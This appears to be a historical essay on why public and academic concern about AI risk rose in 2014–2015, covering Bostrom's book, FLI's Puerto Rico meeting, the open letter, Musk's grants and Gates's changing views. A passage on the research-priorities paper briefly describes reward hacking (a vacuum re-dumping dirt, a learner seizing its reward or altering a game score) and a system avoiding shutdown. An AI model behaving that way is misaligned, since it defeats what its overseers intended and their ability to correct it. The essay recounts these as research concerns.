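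The early objections that Brundage collected were also general, and a person could make or answer any of them without having heard of DeepMind. The researcher Katja Grace doubted that more effort reliably brings faster progress, since she had found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between a technology's funding and its later rate of improvement. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to outrun the rest of the world. Bengio suspected that problems might become so complex that more computing power would stop helping, and pointed out that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. All three objections are serious, and either Hanson's or Bengio's would rule out the fast version of the story if correct.

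Bostrom also took seriously several routes to superintelligence that have nothing to do with machine learning. His second chapter gives seven pages to AI, six to copying a human brain into a computer, and eight to improving biological brains, including a table of the IQ gains that parents might get by selecting among embryos. He concluded that AI was the most plausible route, but someone writing in response to the ImageNet result is unlikely to have spent more pages on improving biological brains than on AI.

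### The AI of 2014 in the first chapter

Bostrom surveys the AI of his day in chapter 1, so any debt to deep learning should be visible there, but the main text never mentions deep learning, ImageNet, DeepMind or Atari. He presents neural networks as one of two fashions that stimulated excitement in the 1990s, along with genetic algorithms, which improve a program by imitating natural selection. His example of a neural network's abilities is telling submarines, mines and sea life apart by sonar. He calls neural networks an important approach but says he does not want to elevate them above the many other techniques in machine learning.

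In the chapter, Bostrom describes object recognition, the task of the ImageNet challenge, as one of the things that had been hard for machines, although he says there had been a fair amount of progress. He credits modern speech recognition to an older statistical method.

The absence of Atari is more surprising, because the chapter has a long table of game-playing programs. It covers checkers, backgammon (including TD-Gammon), chess, crosswords, Scrabble, bridge, poker and FreeCell. The latest dated entries are from 2012, which suggests that Bostrom had largely finished the table before DeepMind published anything. In the entry on Go, he estimates that programs might beat the human world champion in about a decade, but AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players less than two years after the book came out.

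Bostrom could have asked Hassabis and Legg what DeepMind was building, since he thanks them in the acknowledgements for extensive discussions. Perhaps he did, and they asked him not to print it. But he could have written about the ImageNet result without anyone's permission, as it had been public for more than a year when he finished, and he evidently didn't think he needed it for his argument.

Bostrom also expected human-level AI somewhat later than the experts he and Müller had surveyed. Their median answer gave a 10% chance that it would still not exist in 2075, and he thought 10% was too low even for 2100. But he thought superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI sooner than the experts estimated. Their median estimate gave it a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. He also thought an extremely good or extremely bad outcome was more likely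 than they did.

The closest Bostrom comes to discussing recent events is a remark that interest in AI had revived in the previous few years. His evidence is that about 160,000 people signed up for a free online course from Stanford in the autumn of 2011.

In 2016 Bostrom added an afterword "on recent developments in the field" to the paperback of *Superintelligence*, according to Oxford University Press's page for that edition. He left the first chapter's account of neural networks unchanged, along with the forecast for Go, which was already wrong when the paperback went on sale that July. He apparently thought the advances of those years called for an afterword but not for a different argument.

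### Whether machine learning drew the institute to AI

Ough tells the story in an order that complicates this explanation. He writes that AI was coming out of a long slump in the early 2010s, and that FHI's staff, "Bostrom in particular", began to spend more time on what might follow from the era's advances in machine learning. He mentions only afterwards that Bostrom began a book on catastrophic risks. If events happened in that order, progress in AI led to the book, and the book would be part of the technical explanation rather than an alternative to it.

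FHI's own output suggests that it turned to AI earlier. Its list of technical reports, *Archived Papers*, includes one from 2010 on "utility indifference", a method for making an AI not care about certain outcomes, such as whether people switch it off. A survey on machine intelligence followed in 2011. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, Stuart Armstrong joined FHI to work on AI safety in September 2011, and Daniel Dewey joined to do the same in 2012. FHI's next big AI conference took place in December 2012, two months after deep learning's first famous success, the ImageNet win, but the conference website was already online in August. FHI had therefore changed direction before that win.

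Ough could still be right about some earlier advance. Bostrom lists a computer's victory at *Jeopardy!* among the achievements of the period, and self-driving cars were also in the news. It is hard to show that such advances had no effect on researchers who studied the future. But Sandberg gives different reasons for the change. He says that by 2010 the researchers had come to think their work on human enhancement would have little impact compared with work on AI and global catastrophes, and that Bostrom had found the problem of superintelligence much deeper than he expected.

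Sandberg admits that his history is not unbiased. He was writing about his own institute, which looks better if it saw the danger before engineers made it plausible. FHI's annual reports might have settled the question, but Timelines Wiki notes that the institute doesn't seem to have published any between 2011 and 2015. Still, the January 2011 manuscript and the reports of 2010 and 2011 don't depend on anyone's memory of motives. Ough gives no date for the start of the book and quotes Sandberg's history in the same passage, so he may have chosen his order of events only because it was a convenient way to arrange the chapter.

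His description fits the later years better. In 2013 FHI hosted a week-long mathematics workshop that MIRI led and a large conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Stuart Russell gave the keynote. Deep learning was winning contests by then, which may well have made it easier to attract speakers and donors to a subject Bostrom had chosen four years earlier.

### Who read the book, and when

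Even if AI news did not influence Bostrom, it may have influenced his readers. Khatchadourian suggested that the book had "struck a nerve" perhaps because the field had recently made striking advances. This was only a guess, but a comparison with Bostrom's previous book on the subject gives it some support. In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays that Bostrom co-edited and that covered AI among other subjects. It came from the same philosopher, university and publisher as *Superintelligence*, but no public alarm about AI followed. The comparison is rough, because an academic collection on a dozen disasters is harder to sell than a book about one. But it does count against the Doof Media reviewer's idea that the subject had lacked only academic respectability.

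Something besides respectability must have helped in 2014, most obviously the progress of AI or the publicity that Musk provided. The dates fit Musk's publicity better, at least for the first weeks. According to Wikipedia, *Superintelligence* came out in Britain on 3 July. Three weeks later Hanson was disputing its arguments on his blog, writing for people who already followed the subject. Musk recommended the book on 2 August. On 4 August, according to Brundage's list of references, the technology site Gigaom ran an article under a headline about why Musk was right and wrong about AI, which did not name Bostrom.

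News about AI could also have helped sell the book because people misunderstood what it was about. Brundage complained that many opinion pieces tried to refute Musk and Gates by listing what current AI could not do. They missed Bostrom's point that making a superintelligence safe might be so difficult that people should start working on it even if they had decades. If so many critics thought he was writing about the AI of 2014, many buyers probably did too, and every story about a program that could learn would have seemed to them like a reason to read the book.

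We can't tell from the sales figures how much this mattered. Khatchadourian says the book became a New York Times bestseller in 2014. About six years after publication, Oxford reported total sales of more than 250,000 copies in its submission to the REF, which grades research at British universities. That total includes copies bought after AlphaGo had made people curious, and Oxford had good reason to make the number sound impressive. It would be more useful to know how many people had read the book by January 2015, when AI researchers met in Puerto Rico.

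Academic approval came too late to have contributed much to the rise in public attention to AI risk. Brundage sent his review to the journal *Futures* on 4 September 2014, three days after the book's American publication, but it appeared online only in August 2015, when the rise was already over. While attention was rising, most readers had to judge the book by its author's position and by the people who recommended it.

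Some of those people already knew Bostrom. The philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit both received the book as an important work, according to Khatchadourian. Bostrom thanks both in the acknowledgements, and he had once been Parfit's lodger. Musk is in the acknowledgements too, so he had discussed the subject with Bostrom before the book came out and already knew the argument when he wrote his message in August.

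This also bears on the biggest problem with the book as an explanation, which is that the wave began before it was published. Hawking and his co-authors published their article more than two months before *Superintelligence* went on sale, and Musk gave his first warning in June. But Bostrom wrote that he had let many of the book's ideas "seep out" while he was working on it, and the sixty people he thanks for discussions include Russell and Tegmark, two of Hawking's three co-authors, though not Hawking himself. Tegmark had written a paper with Bostrom on doomsday catastrophes in 2005, and Russell had given that keynote in Oxford seven months before the article.

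Bostrom's ideas could have reached the article through either man, although both could have come to worry about AI without him. The printed book is a more plausible cause of what came after July. Musk, Gates and Altman all recommended it, and without it they would have had no single respectable work to point to. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a journalist's book on the same danger, had come out in 2013, but Brundage thought Bostrom's was markedly clearer and more rigorous than anything before it. Without *Superintelligence*, the warnings would probably still have begun in the spring of 2014, but people would have been less likely to take them seriously that autumn.

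## The case that organisers made it happen: the Puerto Rico meeting, the open letter and the grants

A small group of people arranged both the open letter that hundreds of AI researchers signed in January 2015 and a $10 million fund for AI safety research. Bostrom's book had given worried people a respectable work to cite, but its publication doesn't explain the letter or the fund. The organisers had Tallinn's money, famous allies such as Hawking and Musk, and a plan for bringing AI researchers into the discussion. If this explanation is right, an old worry became a public cause because they organised it, and progress in AI mattered mainly because it gave them examples to cite.

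In a New Left Review article on Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, Leonardo Impett described the AI safety movement as a circle of physicists and wealthy industrialists, with some AI researchers involved. He thought it a mistake to believe that it "emerged organically among concerned engineers working in machine-learning laboratories". Impett meant this as a criticism, but the organisers could have agreed with him. In *The AI Wars*, an article on the Future of Life Institute's own website, Conn (2015) wrote that few AI researchers were worried about safety at the start of 2015.

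### A volunteer institute

Tegmark recounts FLI's founding in the epilogue to *Life 3.0*. He founded it with his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, and a Harvard student, Viktoriya Krakovna, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book. Tallinn and the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre were also co-founders. Chita-Tegmark researched autism, and Krakovna was writing a doctorate in statistics, according to *The Future of AI* (2015), FLI's booklet of biographies for the Puerto Rico meeting. Krakovna's field was close to machine learning, but otherwise the founders fit Impett's description well.

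DeepMind's Shane Legg fits this account less well. He wrote his doctorate on theoretical models of superintelligent machines and was publicly worried about AI by 2011, while he was building programs that learn. So the worry existed inside at least one machine-learning laboratory, although Legg already had it before he worked there.

*When Machines Run Amok* (Rose, 2017), a newspaper review of *Life 3.0*, dates the founding of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) to March 2014. FLI's *Our history* gives May, when the institute held a launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A few people probably agreed in March to start it and announced it in May. Tegmark and his co-authors published the Hawking article between those dates, so one of the organisers was involved in the wave of attention to AI risk from the beginning.

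FLI's founders described their aim as "technological stewardship", which could equally have meant working on nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, and FLI did campaign for a treaty against nuclear weapons in 2017. But by January 2015 it was concentrating on human-level AI, according to the University of Washington's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015). Tallinn had been worried about AI for five years by the time FLI began, so this focus isn't surprising.

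DeepMind's Atari program may have strengthened Tegmark's interest. Rose recounts that in 2014 Tegmark watched the program learn Breakout. It was hopeless at first, then improved quickly and found a technique that nobody at DeepMind had thought of. Tegmark saw this as a glimpse of how a machine might come to have general intelligence. This is the clearest sign that the Atari work impressed an organiser, and Tegmark was the most active one. But Rose gives no month, so Tegmark may have seen the program after FLI had already chosen its subject. Tegmark published the story in 2017, when AlphaGo had made DeepMind famous and its early work looked more important.

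The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had no paid staff at first. Krakovna coordinated the volunteers, according to FLI. János Kramár, who helped organise its events, had spent part of the summer of 2010 at the institute that became MIRI and had since worked for a year in algorithmic trading.

### The guest list in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited AI researchers from universities and companies to San Juan, along with economists, lawyers and philosophers. Tallinn paid for the meeting, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended it. The caption to the group photograph FLI published lists 79 people. At least ten of them worked for Google, including DeepMind, and another ten for FHI or MIRI.

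Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet, attended the meeting, as did Richard Sutton, whose early work on reinforcement learning underlies the kind of method DeepMind used. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio are not in the photograph or the booklet of biographies, although all three signed the letter afterwards. Most of the senior academics at the meeting, such as Stuart Russell and Cornell's Bart Selman, had made their names in other branches of AI.

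The organising committee probably helped to attract AI researchers. All eleven members worked on AI except Tegmark and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. They included Russell and Google's Peter Norvig, who had together written the field's standard textbook. A professor who would have ignored an invitation from a cosmologist or from Yudkowsky might well have accepted one from Russell and Norvig.

FLI wanted people to speak candidly, so it kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission. It did not make the meeting public until it was over. Researchers had some reason to be nervous about publicity. A fortnight after the meeting, Walsh (2015), a professor of AI, calmly explained in *Artificial intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* why he had signed the letter, but the website illustrated his article with a wall painting from the *Terminator*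 films.

The organisers also left the most contentious subject until late in the programme. The opening talks covered law, economics, human-level AI and the long-term future, and the participants spent Saturday afternoon on jobs and the economy. On Sunday morning Hassabis and others discussed whether and when people would build human-level AI, and the organisers asked them in the programme to put off questions about what such machines might do. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke at four o'clock that afternoon in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Yudkowsky and Legg on the panel. By then the participants had spent two days together, including more than two hours each afternoon in small groups on the beach.

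This was a good way to introduce AI researchers to an argument that many of them associated with science fiction. It would have worked less well if they had thought human-level AI was impossible or many centuries away, but most of the AI researchers at the meeting guessed that it would arrive before 2060, according to an FLI explainer reprinted by Pressenza. In Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012–13, the median expert had already given it a 50% chance by 2040. "Before 2060" is too vague to compare closely with that estimate, but it gives no sign that the results of 2013 and 2014 had made researchers expect human-level AI much sooner.

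The participants helped draw up a list of research worth doing, which did not require them to agree about dates or how bad the danger was. FLI wrote a letter in support of the list.

### What the signatories agreed to

Much of the four-paragraph letter is about how good AI could be. The signatories wrote that they could not predict what people might achieve with more intelligence at their disposal, but that ending disease and poverty was "not unfathomable". They mentioned danger only as "potential pitfalls", which they did not describe. They asked for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and attached a paper with examples.

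The open letter, as published by the Future of Life Institute, gives progress in AI as the reason for acting now and lists six areas of success: speech recognition, image classification, self-driving cars, machine translation, walking robots and question answering. Image classification presumably refers to ImageNet and the work that followed it. Game-playing is not on the list, although DeepMind's three founders all signed the letter and had helped to organise the meeting. They were well placed to get the Atari program mentioned if it had been what brought people to Puerto Rico.

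The letter's signatories also made a version of the argument about money. They wrote that once an ability becomes commercially valuable, even a small improvement is worth a lot of money, so companies invest more in research and progress continues. They did not name any company or purchase.

FLI described the pace of progress differently to different audiences. The researchers signed a letter saying that AI was "progressing steadily". On the day FLI announced the letter, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) summarised it for FLI's readers as an argument from "rapid progress". The explainer attributed the sudden headlines to "recent breakthroughs" and said that AI had passed milestones that experts had recently thought were decades away. It's hard to know how much weight to give the explainer's account, because an organisation that wants research to begin now has a reason to say that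 time is short.

### The research-priorities paper

Russell, Tegmark and FHI's Daniel Dewey drafted the attached paper, and Hassabis was one of many people who commented on it. In the January 2015 version published by the Future of Life Institute, the three put short-term problems first. These included unemployment, the legal liability of self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy.

They then divided the technical work into four kinds. *Verification* means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and *validity* means making sure that a system that meets them doesn't behave in unwanted ways. *Security* is protection against deliberate manipulation, and *control* is people's ability to correct a system once it is running.

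The difference between verification and validity matters most for the connection with superintelligence. A proof about an AI system has the form

$$\text{if the environment satisfies } \varphi, \text{ then the behaviour satisfies } \psi.$$

Such a proof can be correct but unhelpful if the assumption $\varphi$ is false in the real world or the requirement $\psi$ isn't what people really wanted. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. This meets the requirement but doesn't keep the floor clean, which is what the owner wanted.

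This is an ordinary engineering mistake, and people can want to avoid it without believing in superintelligence. But it is also Bostrom's main worry on a small scale. In the long-term part of the paper, Russell and his co-authors applied the same four headings to machines far more capable than any that existed. They warned that a very capable reinforcement learner might try to take control of its own reward signal. For example, a powerful successor to the Atari program might find it easier to alter the score than to play the game. They also repeated Bostrom's point that a capable system would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

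The paper therefore contains much of the case for AI risk, in mild language and mostly in its second half. It discusses superintelligence only in the last section before the conclusion, largely by quoting earlier projects. One quotation, from a panel that Horvitz and Selman chaired in 2008–09, records "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. The paper's more than ninety references include Bostrom's book but neither the Atari preprint nor the AlexNet paper.

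To justify spending money on the long-term problems, the three authors compared the research with home insurance, which most people think is worth having even though few expect their house to burn down. In the version for *AI Magazine*, the Future of Life Institute team added that Ernest Rutherford had called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, so an expert's confidence that something won't happen is a poor reason to treat its probability as zero.

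We can put the insurance argument in symbols. Suppose that AI has a probability $p$ of causing a disaster that costs $D$, and that research would reduce this probability by a fraction $r$. The research is worth its cost $c$ if

$$p\,r\,D > c.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the disaster would cost $1 trillion and the research would cut its probability by 1%. Then $10 million is well spent as long as $p$ is greater than one in a thousand. The weak point is $r$, because nobody knew whether research done in 2015 would still be useful for machines built decades later. Nobody knew the probability of a disaster from AI either, whereas insurers know how often houses burn down.

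The argument isn't specific to 2015, since anyone who thought in 1995 that the probability was one in a hundred had the same reason to pay for research. Recent progress strengthens the argument only by making it harder to insist that the probability is practically zero, and fairly general progress is enough to do that.

### Who signed, and why

The letter appeared with about 70 signatures and had more than 4,000 a week later, according to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign against autonomous weapons. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed the text, which the Future of Life Institute supplied. The total later passed 8,000.

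Toby Walsh signed the letter early but was not one of the organisers, and he explained his reasons within a week. He thought that AI capable of threatening society was probably still some way off, and he said many of his colleagues agreed. Researchers had been predicting for 30 or 40 years that it would take another 30 or 40 years, and he expected the same. Climate change seemed to him a more immediate danger. He most wanted early discussion of autonomous weapons and AI's effect on work, both of which the paper attached to the letter covered.

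Someone with these views could sign the letter without changing their mind about anything, which is probably the main reason it attracted so many researchers. Company scientists could also sign it without criticising their employers, because it contained no request to stop or slow down their work. Signing was easier still for DeepMind's founders, because the letter presented building AI and making it safe as parts of the same job, which is how they had described their own company.

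Walsh also quoted recent warnings by Hawking and Musk and described the letter as a response to such concerns. By this account, AI researchers were reacting to the publicity of 2014, much as those at the NIPS banquet had felt they must join the debate or let others speak for them. He did not cite any recent research result as his reason for signing.

The letter then brought more publicity. Galef listed thirteen outlets that had covered it, including the BBC and CNBC. Hawking's and Musk's signatures attracted the press, while the researchers' signatures gave the letter credibility, and neither group could easily have done both. Readers who knew what Hawking and Musk had been saying could easily get the impression that the leaders of the field shared the two men's fears.

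### Musk's gift and the grants

FLI announced Musk's $10 million donation four days after the letter. In the announcement, reprinted in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015), Musk pointed to "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" and said he agreed with them. He had been worried for some time, so the letter can't have convinced him that AI was dangerous. It may have convinced him that serious researchers would use the money, and it gave him a better public reason for donating than his own fears.

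CSER (2015) noted that Musk's gift followed his attendance at the meeting, and that most of it would go to technical research on AI. Tallinn had paid for a meeting that led to a letter, and the letter helped bring in a far larger gift from Musk. This sequence is the best evidence for the organisers' importance, because each step gave them the means to take the next.

FLI then invited applications, and by the end of March it had received about 300, for grants totalling about $100 million (Future of Life Institute, 2015). Reviewers invited roughly the top quarter to submit full proposals by 17 May. On 1 July FLI announced that 37 projects would share about $7 million, so about one applicant in eight succeeded. Kumar reported that FLI would keep the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for whichever areas proved most promising.

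The other donor was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker set up by GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. It had named risks from AI as a priority in March 2015, and one of its staff, Howie Lempel, had attended the Puerto Rico meeting. Lempel reviewed the first applications with Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic. They found more good proposals than the $6 million set aside for this round could fund, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the total.

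Open Philanthropy's contribution also let FLI fund shorter projects. FLI had to distribute Musk's donation in equal parts of $2 million a year over three years, so funding a one-year project from it would have left some of the money for the second and third years unallocated. To fit this schedule, some other applicants agreed to spread their work over a longer period.

The largest award went to a research centre run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* puts the award at $1.5 million, about a fifth of the total. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (2015) names the recipients as FHI and CSER. The other awards were much smaller. A study of how to keep autonomous weapons under human control received $136,000, and AI Impacts, a project on forecasting AI, received $49,310,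 according to Grace's *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015).

Three of the projects were about programs that learn what people want by observing them. Others were about getting AI systems to explain their decisions, managing the economic effects of AI, and keeping the goals of superintelligent systems in line with human values. Tom Dietterich, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received money to study how a learning program could recognise situations its designers had not foreseen.

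When the awards came out, Tegmark said in an interview carried by Malay Mail (2015) that all previous investment had gone into making AI more intelligent and that this was the first in managing it wisely. That was an exaggeration, because Tallinn had supported MIRI and FHI for years. But ordinary university researchers could now compete for the money, and Open Philanthropy thought these were the first grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on the subject.

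Many of the winners were still people the organisers knew. At least eight people in the booklet of biographies from Puerto Rico received grants or worked on funded projects, including Russell, Dietterich and two doctoral students, Paul Christiano and Owain Evans. This overlap shows how much the new field depended on who had been invited to one meeting, but it doesn't mean the competition was unfair. The meeting had brought together many of the people most interested in the subject, and Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended the final selection, saw no undue preference for either established AI-safety researchers or mainstream academics.

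### Whether the researchers would have come without deep learning

The organisers might have succeeded only because deep learning had made AI look important. Without deep learning, Tegmark could still have booked a venue in Puerto Rico and Tallinn could still have paid for it, but perhaps nobody from Google would have come.

Some researchers would very likely have come to the Puerto Rico meeting even without deep learning's recent successes. Horvitz and Selman had run their panel on the long-term future of AI several years before the ImageNet win, and the letter's signatories presented their work as a continuation of that panel. Russell and Dietterich had not built their careers on deep learning. Several of the successes listed in the letter, such as self-driving cars and walking robots, relied little on it at the time.

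Industry's presence at the meeting is harder to explain without deep learning. Google sent its general counsel, Kent Walker, as well as researchers, and probably would not have done so for a technology with no commercial prospects. The booklet describes Hassabis as the leader of Google's work on general AI, a job he had because Google had bought DeepMind. Without deep learning, that job might not have existed. The meeting would then have been more like an academic workshop attended by some AI-risk writers, and fewer of the letter's signatories would have been people Musk could describe as leading researchers.

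The grants are evidence against a closer connection between deep learning's results and concern about AI risk. Open Philanthropy noticed that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the funded projects, and that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds. It suspected that the awards were too small for the effort involved, since FLI had advised finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Companies were then paying deep-learning researchers very well, so these researchers had little need for grants of that size. Still, if their own results had alarmed them, more of them would probably have wanted to do this research.

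FLI gave two different explanations for why the subject had spread. In its explainer, FLI credited breakthroughs in AI. Conn, looking back in December 2015, wrote that researchers' indifference had "changed quickly" that year and listed the reasons: Bostrom's book, the Puerto Rico meeting, two open letters, articles quoting famous people, Musk's donation, money for a new research centre and the founding of OpenAI. None of these is a technical result. FLI had an interest in both explanations, since the first made its work seem urgent and the second made it seem effective. Conn's list is more informative because it names particular events, while the explainer refers only to unnamed milestones.

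The organisers explain only part of the attention AI risk received. They did not arrange Musk's first warnings or write Bostrom's book, and newspapers had been covering the subject for months before the Puerto Rico meeting. But the letter and the grants would not have existed without them, and it was these that drew in large numbers of AI researchers. In the Montreal laboratory, the long email argument about superhuman AI began with an attack on FLI's letter. The ImageNet result had not started one in the more than two years before that.

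## What Hawking, Gates and Wozniak said had moved them

If DeepMind's progress frightened the famous people who warned about AI, at least some of them should have mentioned it. Musk did, in his deleted comment of November 2014. Hawking, Gates and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak did not mention the company in any of their remarks that made the news between April 2014 and March 2015. They cited other machines, books and people instead, and we mostly know what prompted them to speak.

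### Who wrote the Hawking article

The Huffington Post published the article that started the wave of warnings, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), on the weekend the film *Transcendence* opened. Twelve days later The Independent ran a version with the same argument and most of the same wording, under a headline that named only Hawking. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek wrote that humanity was preparing for AI roughly as if a superior alien civilisation had said it would arrive in a few decades and people had replied that they would leave the lights on.

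The Independent made small changes. It changed the aliens' text message to an ordinary message and cut a phrase saying that the question was not only for "scientists, industrialists and generals". It also listed Russell, the only AI researcher among the four, ahead of Tegmark. Wei's *We should take Skynet seriously* reproduced the Huffington Post's order, in which Tegmark came straight after Hawking.

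Hawking's name attracted most of the attention, but he may not have written much of the article. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, guessed on his blog that Tegmark had initiated and written it, because an earlier text of Tegmark's was very similar in content and style. *Life As We Know It*, an essay by Tegmark published by Edge, supports this guess. The essay and the article both begin their argument with the point that no physical law stops particles from computing better than brains do. Both credit Good with the idea of self-improving machines and the writer Vernor Vinge with the word "singularity". Both then describe such machines outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing researchers and "out-manipulating" human leaders.

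Tegmark's essay mentions nothing later than 2012 and seems to date from early 2013. If so, he had written down most of the argument before DeepMind posted its Atari preprint and about a year before Google bought the company. He would not have got the argument from DeepMind's results, although they may have made him keener to repeat it.

Tegmark's essay listed three tasks at which machines had beaten people: chess, *Jeopardy!* and driving. (Nevada had licensed a self-driving car in 2012.) By April 2014 he and his co-authors had dropped chess and added the digital assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. They were evidently looking for fresh examples, since Microsoft had announced Cortana only that month, but they chose things a reader might have on a phone over DeepMind's Atari program, which was only four months old.

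They also added the sentence about an "IT arms race fuelled by unprecedented investments". The essay contains nothing like it, and Google's purchase of DeepMind was one of the most conspicuous AI investments in the months before the article, so they may well have had it in mind. The sentence is the article's best support for the explanation based on money, but the rest of the argument would work without it.

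They complained that so few people were studying the dangers, but they didn't mention the ethics board that Google was planning for DeepMind's technology. The board would have been an obvious thing to praise or call inadequate, and the Huffington Post had covered it less than three months earlier.

The authors had ties to the institutes they recommended. CSER announced the article on its website as the work of three of its advisers, and Tegmark had just founded FLI, which Hawking also came to advise. The article is therefore better evidence of what the organisers could do with a famous name and a film to write about than of what had alarmed Hawking, who may have done little more than agree with a draft.

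### Hawking's speech software

In a BBC interview broadcast on 2 December 2014, Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Newspapers around the world repeated the remark. According to City A.M.'s *Stephen Hawking*, he was answering a question about the AI in the system he used to speak.

Motor neurone disease had paralysed Hawking, and Intel had built him new software to help him write faster. The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?* explained that the software modelled the words he had used before and predicted which he would want next, much as a phone does. He demonstrated it that day. AI was only one of several subjects in the interview, which also covered the dangers of the internet, including its use by terrorists.

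AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) quotes Hawking as saying that the primitive forms of AI that already existed had been very useful. He worried that a later kind would "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution held people back. This is Good's argument with a comparison to evolution added, and it doesn't depend on any result from the previous two years.

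At the end of 2014, City A.M. did connect his warning with a recent advance, but its example was a chatbot rather than a program that played Atari. Its reporter wrote that robots were getting smarter and that in June a computer program had become the first to pass the Turing test, by fooling enough human judges into thinking it was a person.

### Gates changes his mind

Gates is the most useful of the three because he had discussed the subject before the wave and had not been worried. In 2010, two years before the ImageNet win, he replied to a book by the writer Matt Ridley and noted that some people would put "super-intelligent computers" on a list of future problems. His own list included bioterrorism and pandemics, which he called the only threats he could foresee that might kill more than a billion people. In *Superintelligent AI mentioned as a possible risk by Bill Gates*, LessWrong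 users wondered who had told him about the idea and suggested Bostrom, Hawking, Martin Rees and the computer scientist Bill Joy.

Gates was still relaxed about AI on 28 May 2013, when a young member of an Australian television audience asked him whether it would ever surpass the human mind. Emerj's *All Bill Gates' Artificial Intelligence Quotes* records that he expected it to take "at least five times as long as Ray Kurzweil says". He thought that the problem was solvable and that climate change would come first. A deep learning system had won the ImageNet challenge seven months earlier, and Google had bought Hinton's company. Gates either had not followed this closely or had not been much impressed by it.

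By January 2015 Gates sounded quite different. On the 21st, a week before his better-known answer on Reddit, Medium published an interview in which the journalist Steven Levy asked where he stood in the "raging debate" over whether AI threatened humanity. The LessWrong post *Bill Gates* quotes the exchange. Gates named two threats. One was that machines would replace workers too quickly, which might become a serious problem in twenty or thirty years. The other was a strong AI that controlled resources and had goals that conflicted with people's. He didn't want to stop or slow the work, but he placed himself nearer to "the Elon Musk, Bill Joy camp" than to "the Google camp".

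Joy had written a famous essay in 2000 urging researchers to give up some dangerous technologies, so he was an odd ally for someone who did not want to slow anything down. It is also odd that Gates treated Google as the side that wasn't worried, because Google by then owned DeepMind, whose founders had helped to organise the Puerto Rico meeting. Gates may have been thinking of Page, but he doesn't seem to have meant DeepMind's founders.

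On Reddit, Gates said much the same in five sentences, naming only Musk. The user he was answering had also asked whether encrypting everything on the internet could protect people from superintelligent machines, and Quartz noted that Gates ignored that part. Emerj complained that much of the later press coverage just repeated this short answer.

Gates explained his reasons most fully on 29 March 2015 at the Boao Forum in China, where he appeared with Musk and Robin Li, the head of Baidu. He said his views were close to Musk's and recommended *Superintelligence*. He argued that evolution has given people a general-purpose learning algorithm, but that it runs on a very slow computer with little memory, which can send data to other computers only by talking. If the same algorithm ran in silicon, he said, it would be superhuman almost at once. He asked how anyone could fail to see "what a huge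 challenge this is".

Hassabis, too, said DeepMind had built a general-purpose learning algorithm, and the *Nature* paper had come out a month earlier, so Gates could have got the phrase from there. But the idea that one algorithm might explain most of human learning was common among technologists, and Bostrom's book, which Gates had just recommended, makes the same comparison between slow brains and fast computers.

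Gates's dates may have moved a little. Tegmark's essay gives Kurzweil's forecast as 2030, which was 17 years away when Gates spoke in Australia in 2013. Five times that is 85 years, so Gates was putting machines that match human judgement at about 2098 or later. In 2015 he expected AI to become a concern "a few decades" after machines had taken over many jobs. Adding that to the twenty or thirty years he had given Levy gives roughly the 2060s or 2070s. These were offhand answers to different questions, so the gap of about thirty years could mean nothing. If it does mean something, progress in AI had probably affected him. Even so, he was worrying about something he placed half a century away, which suggests he didn't think a program playing Breakout was nearly dangerous.

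Gates's later statements point mainly to books. At a technology conference in June 2016, he again recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, along with a book about machine learning, according to Quartz's *Bill Gates says these are the two books we should all read*. In 2023 he listed *Superintelligence* among three books that had shaped his thinking about AI.

In August 2026 Gates gave a much more urgent warning, and this time he said that progress had moved him. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026) reports that recent improvements had far surpassed his expectations. He said technology had truly stunned him three times: in 1980, when he saw a graphical user interface; in 2022, when OpenAI's leaders came to his house to show him what became ChatGPT; and in 2026, when he looked closely at Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.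 None of these dates is near 2014. Gates, looking back over his career at 70, may have left things out, and an advance could have worried him without stunning him. But he is clearly willing to credit a demonstration that affected him, and he credited none in 2015.

### Wozniak and the family pets

Wozniak gave his warning in an interview with The Australian Financial Review that also covered the Apple Watch and whether Apple should make cars. VentureBeat's *Woz goes off leash* mentioned the watch in its headline. The story had reached other outlets by 24 March 2015, judging from TVWeek's *Steve Wozniak on Humanity's Grim Outlook* (2015).

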